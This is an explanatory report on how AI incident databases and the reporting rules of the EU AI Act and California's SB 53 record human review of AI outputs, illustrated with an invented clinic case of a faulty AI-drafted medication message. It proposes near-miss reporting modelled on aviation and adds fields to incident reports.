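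| | AI Incident Database | OECD framework | Dixon and Frase's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the output | In the description | Partly, through the system's level of autonomy | Partly, under existing safeguards |
| A person changed it | In the description | In the description | In the description |
| A person rejected it | In the description | Only a mistaken override has its own option | Partly, as a near miss that someone intercepted |
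| The colleague's discarded draft | Normally left out | Could count as a hazard | A near miss that the clinic must report |

The AI Incident Database has fields for the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever was harmed, but none for a reviewer's decision. Anyone recording that a nurse edited the message has to fit it into a description of about 500 characters. Researchers have also labelled some entries with one of three levels for how independently the system worked. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the most supervised level is for systems that make suggestions to a human who "actively chooses to proceed". The nurse's message would get this label, even though the nurse may never have read the tablet line.

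The OECD framework has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident, and the options include "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse". Perset and colleagues' example of overreliance is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion. One of their examples of human error is a driver who stops an autonomous car from changing lanes, unaware that the car has detected a collision. A reporter can therefore record a mistaken acceptance or a mistaken override. There is no option for a correct rejection, or for an edit that fixed one fault and missed another.

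Combining overreliance with intentional misuse is a poor choice because it would put the nurse in the same category as someone who uses face recognition to spy on people. It would also omit that the clinic didn't let nurses change medication advice.

Dixon and Frase's proposal comes closest to what an investigator needs. Its "optionality" field covers whether people could accept, challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output. The clinic could use it to report that nurses could correct dates but not medication. However, the proposal has no field for which of these options people used. Dixon and Frase would leave some of that to an independent agency, similar to the NTSB, which would investigate how far users trusted and relied on the system. The agency would need decision records to do this well.

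### What the news leaves out

The public databases depend heavily on journalists. Every report added to the AI Incident Database needs the web address of a published source, so the clinic couldn't submit its private log. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically collects cases from news outlets selected by web traffic. In 2025 the OECD planned to let people submit incidents directly as well.

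News reports rarely contain the first draft, the review time or the reviewer's permissions. In the London case of the false diabetes diagnosis, the only public account of the abandoned correction was a doctor's statement to a reporter. Dixon and Frase found a similar gap in technical details, probably because developers often don't publish them.

Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably has too many cases from wealthy countries, famous companies and the English-language press, and too few from inside private organisations. The database also has almost no cases of successful human review, because a wrong draft that a reviewer discards isn't news. When a reviewer appears in a published case, the review has usually failed, so someone who judged human review from these cases would underestimate how often it works.

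### Article 73 of the EU's AI Act

Regulators can require information that journalists never see. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

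The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

A provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. The draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident, after which they must tell the authorities. A deployer that can't reach the provider takes on the provider's reporting duties.

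The decision record could determine whether an incident is reportable. The Commission's examples of indirect harm include a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI misread a scan, so a human decision between the output and the harm doesn't remove the duty to report. But the Commission's draft excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users", and a provider could argue that the nurse's oversight was unexpected. That argument would be hard to sustain if a month of records showed that reviewers missed about half of the faulty AI drafts.

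Until it has told the authorities, a provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives changes to log files as an example. If the clinic's provider had this duty, it should save the outdated medication list and notify the authorities before replacing it. It could do this within the hour.

Article 73 would probably not cover the clinic's incident, because a tool that drafts replies to patients isn't automatically high-risk. If the tool were a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the harm to the patient's health would fall under the EU's medical device rules. Those rules may suit this case better because they count user errors caused by a product's ergonomic features as incidents, and a medication list hidden behind a closed panel could be such a feature.

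Near misses don't qualify, because the Act's definition requires an event that leads to harm. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary, says the guidance also covers systems that "may cause" such harm, which could mislead a company into thinking it must report near misses.

The Commission published its draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, in September 2025. It then expected the reporting duty to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027. According to OlarteMoure, the template has five sections, including one on administrative details and one on the system. The draft guidance has no instruction to describe what a reviewer saw or did, so a provider that has this information should add it to its account of the incident.

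Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the template for these reports and notes that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The limits of the Act's reporting duties are already in dispute. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but may not have to report future ones.

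### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text published by Counsel Stack. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Members of the public can also report incidents.

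The reporting threshold is far above anything that happened at the clinic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says reportable events include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Under the law, the company must describe the incident, give its date and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but doesn't have to say whether a person reviewed or tried to stop what the model did.

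This omission matters most for AI agents. If an agent caused a death after an employee had refused it permission, the refusal would be central to the investigation, but a report could comply with the law without mentioning it.

People can't obtain individual incident reports through records requests, and the copies for legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). However, the state must publish an annual report on the incidents, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

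### The case for reporting rejections as near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

A discarded AI draft can contain the same kind of warning. Dixon and Frase argue that near misses differ from incidents only in outcome, and also show what prevented the harm. At the clinic, the colleague's rejection would show that an open medication list and permission to rewrite the draft were enough to catch the error, whereas a report on the nurse's message alone would show only that review had failed.

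The AI Incident Database uses a narrower definition, counting a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a scammer. A safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't count, and the database's guide says an AI system can include its human operators. A reviewer whose job is to check drafts is therefore probably closer to a safeguard than to an independent intervention. The guide also normally excludes errors that someone catches in a private draft.

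That rule is reasonable for a public archive with limited staff, but poor for learning about oversight. The colleague caught the error, as the clinic intended, but the nurse had the same job and missed it. Other clinics need to know that the safeguard nearly failed.

### How aviation collects near misses

The TWA crash led the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report hazards and mistakes, including their own. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

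1. A pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details.
2. Safety analysts read it, and may phone the pilot with questions.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, with a date stamp, and keeps no copy of it.
4. Analysts remove or generalise other details that could identify people, such as exact dates and company names, before a report enters the public database.
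5. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. NASA can't order them to do so.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish pilots, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the system doesn't protect. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence, and the pilot had no finding of a violation in the previous five years.

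Under similar rules, a nurse who noticed a wrong dose in a message an hour after sending it, and corrected it before the patient took anything, could report the mistake without being punished by the nursing board. The nurse whose message put the patient in hospital would get no immunity, because the patient had already been harmed. The colleague who discarded the faulty draft did nothing wrong and would mainly need protection from retaliation by their employer.

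After NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, nobody can go back to the pilot with new questions. A similar system for AI would lose the link to the decision record, so the clinic should keep its own copy of the report and note the record's number on it.

The reports are good at showing that a hazard exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. If reports of a certain mistake rise from 20 to 40 a month, pilots may be making it twice as often, or a newsletter may have reminded them to report it. Immunity also gives people an extra reason to report events that could get them into trouble. The number of separate events reported is therefore a minimum, and the true total could be slightly or much higher.

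Several proposals would bring parts of this model to AI. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a confidential national reporting hub, probably run by the US standards agency NIST, where only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers broadly support incident reporting, but their designs and goals differ and sometimes conflict.

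### Filtering out matters of taste

Reporting every rejected AI draft could overload an incident database. People who review AI drafts reject them every day, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, whereas pilots rarely have a near miss. If 1,000 clinics each reported 60 rejections and substantive edits a month, as many as the invented clinic had, they would send 720,000 reports a year. NASA's aviation reporting system receives roughly 100,000. Dixon and Frase also worry about overload, and for that reason would exclude general risks and hazardous conditions from mandatory reporting.

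A clinic could reduce the number with four steps:

1. Check whether the output was wrong, as opposed to too long, badly worded or unnecessary. If it wasn't wrong, keep the record at the clinic.
2. Ask whether someone would have had to contact the patient urgently if the clinic had used the output unchanged. If so, report it, even if it happened only once.
3. Count how often reviewers have caught the same fault. If they have caught it three times in 30 days, send one report for the whole group.
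4. Keep everything else at the clinic, and count it again next month.

The clinic's reviewers rejected or substantively edited 60 drafts, and 20 of those had nothing wrong with them. Suppose the other 40 divide as follows.

| Drafts | Number | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Minor faults that didn't recur often enough | 25 | 0 |
| The same wrong phone number for the clinic | 11 | 1 |
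| Faults that could have caused serious harm | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 5 |

If 1,000 clinics each sent five reports a month, a national body would receive 60,000 a year, which it could plausibly handle. Someone at each clinic would spend two hours a month sorting the 60 drafts, at two minutes each.

The colleague's discarded draft of 12 May easily qualifies, even though nobody at the clinic yet knew of another case. The draft was wrong, and if the clinic had sent the message, it would have had to phone the patient that day, because naproxen can cause stomach bleeding and kidney damage in some people.

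It passes only because the colleague typed "Wrong. She stopped this on 6 May." If the record had shown only "discard", whoever sorted the records might have taken it for a complaint about tone. Monthly sorting would also have been too late for the nurse's patient, so a rejection that someone marks as unsafe should go to the clinic's manager and the tool's provider the same day. The national report is for other clinics and would probably not have reached anyone in time to prevent this incident.

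The filter misses minor faults that occur once at each of many clinics. The provider might notice them if every clinic sent it monthly counts by type of fault and software version, without any patient's text. The threshold of three in 30 days is only a starting point, since a clinic with ten times as many drafts would need a higher one.

### Fields to add to an incident report

The existing forms could cover human review with seven more fields. The table gives the clinic's entries for the nurse's message. The organisation puts part of the information in the report and keeps the rest for investigators, as in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

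| Field | Published | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer did | Edited the draft but left the harmful line | The decision record, with a code for the nurse |
| What the reviewer could do | Correct dates and names, or refer the draft to a doctor | Access settings and written instructions |
| Time for review | Under 30 seconds | Shown 10:14:05, sent 10:14:16 |
| Fault in the output | Advice to keep taking a painkiller that a doctor had stopped | The first draft and the message as sent |
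| How people discovered it | The patient went into hospital | The hospital's call and later messages |
| Earlier rejections of the same fault | One, two weeks before | The colleague's record and typed reason |
| System | Product name and version | Prompt, model settings and the list copied on 1 May |

For a near miss, the reporter would fill in the same fields and describe the rejection. Every field has to allow "unknown" as an answer, or people will guess. The field "What the reviewer did" should have the same options as the decision record, including "no response", so that software can copy the answer across.

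A reader of the published column can see that the nurse had limited powers and spent little time, and an investigator with the other column can work out why. The published column includes no judgment that the nurse was careless or that the clinic's rules were at fault.

### Objections to sharing the records

Companies may object that the reports would reveal trade secrets. Prompts and model settings stay in the held column for that reason, but the objection is much weaker for the product's name and version, which every customer already knows. A provider might still want to hide how often reviewers reject its drafts, because competitors could use the figure in advertising. But a warning is nearly useless to another clinic if it doesn't identify the product.

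In a small town, a date, a drug and a hospital admission may be enough to identify the patient, and a shift rota may be enough to identify the nurse. To protect their privacy, the clinic can publish the month instead of the date and a range instead of the exact review time. If the illness is rare, it may also have to leave out the drug, which makes the report less useful. Atherton and McGregor similarly prefer a general description, such as "elderly scam victims", to a name unless the person's identity matters to the case.

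The most serious objection is that the reports would produce misleading statistics. Suppose a neighbouring clinic also handles 2,000 drafts with the same tool but reports no faults, because its nurses never open the medication list. In a league table, it would look safer than the clinic that reported five faults, even if the table showed faults per draft. If regulators ranked clinics this way, a clinic could most easily improve its rank by no longer reporting faults.

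Atherton and McGregor likewise warn researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates. A regulator that wants a rate should ask each clinic to have an independent clinician check a random sample of accepted drafts. Near-miss reports can tell that clinician which faults to look for, such as advice based on a medication list that hasn't changed since 1 May.
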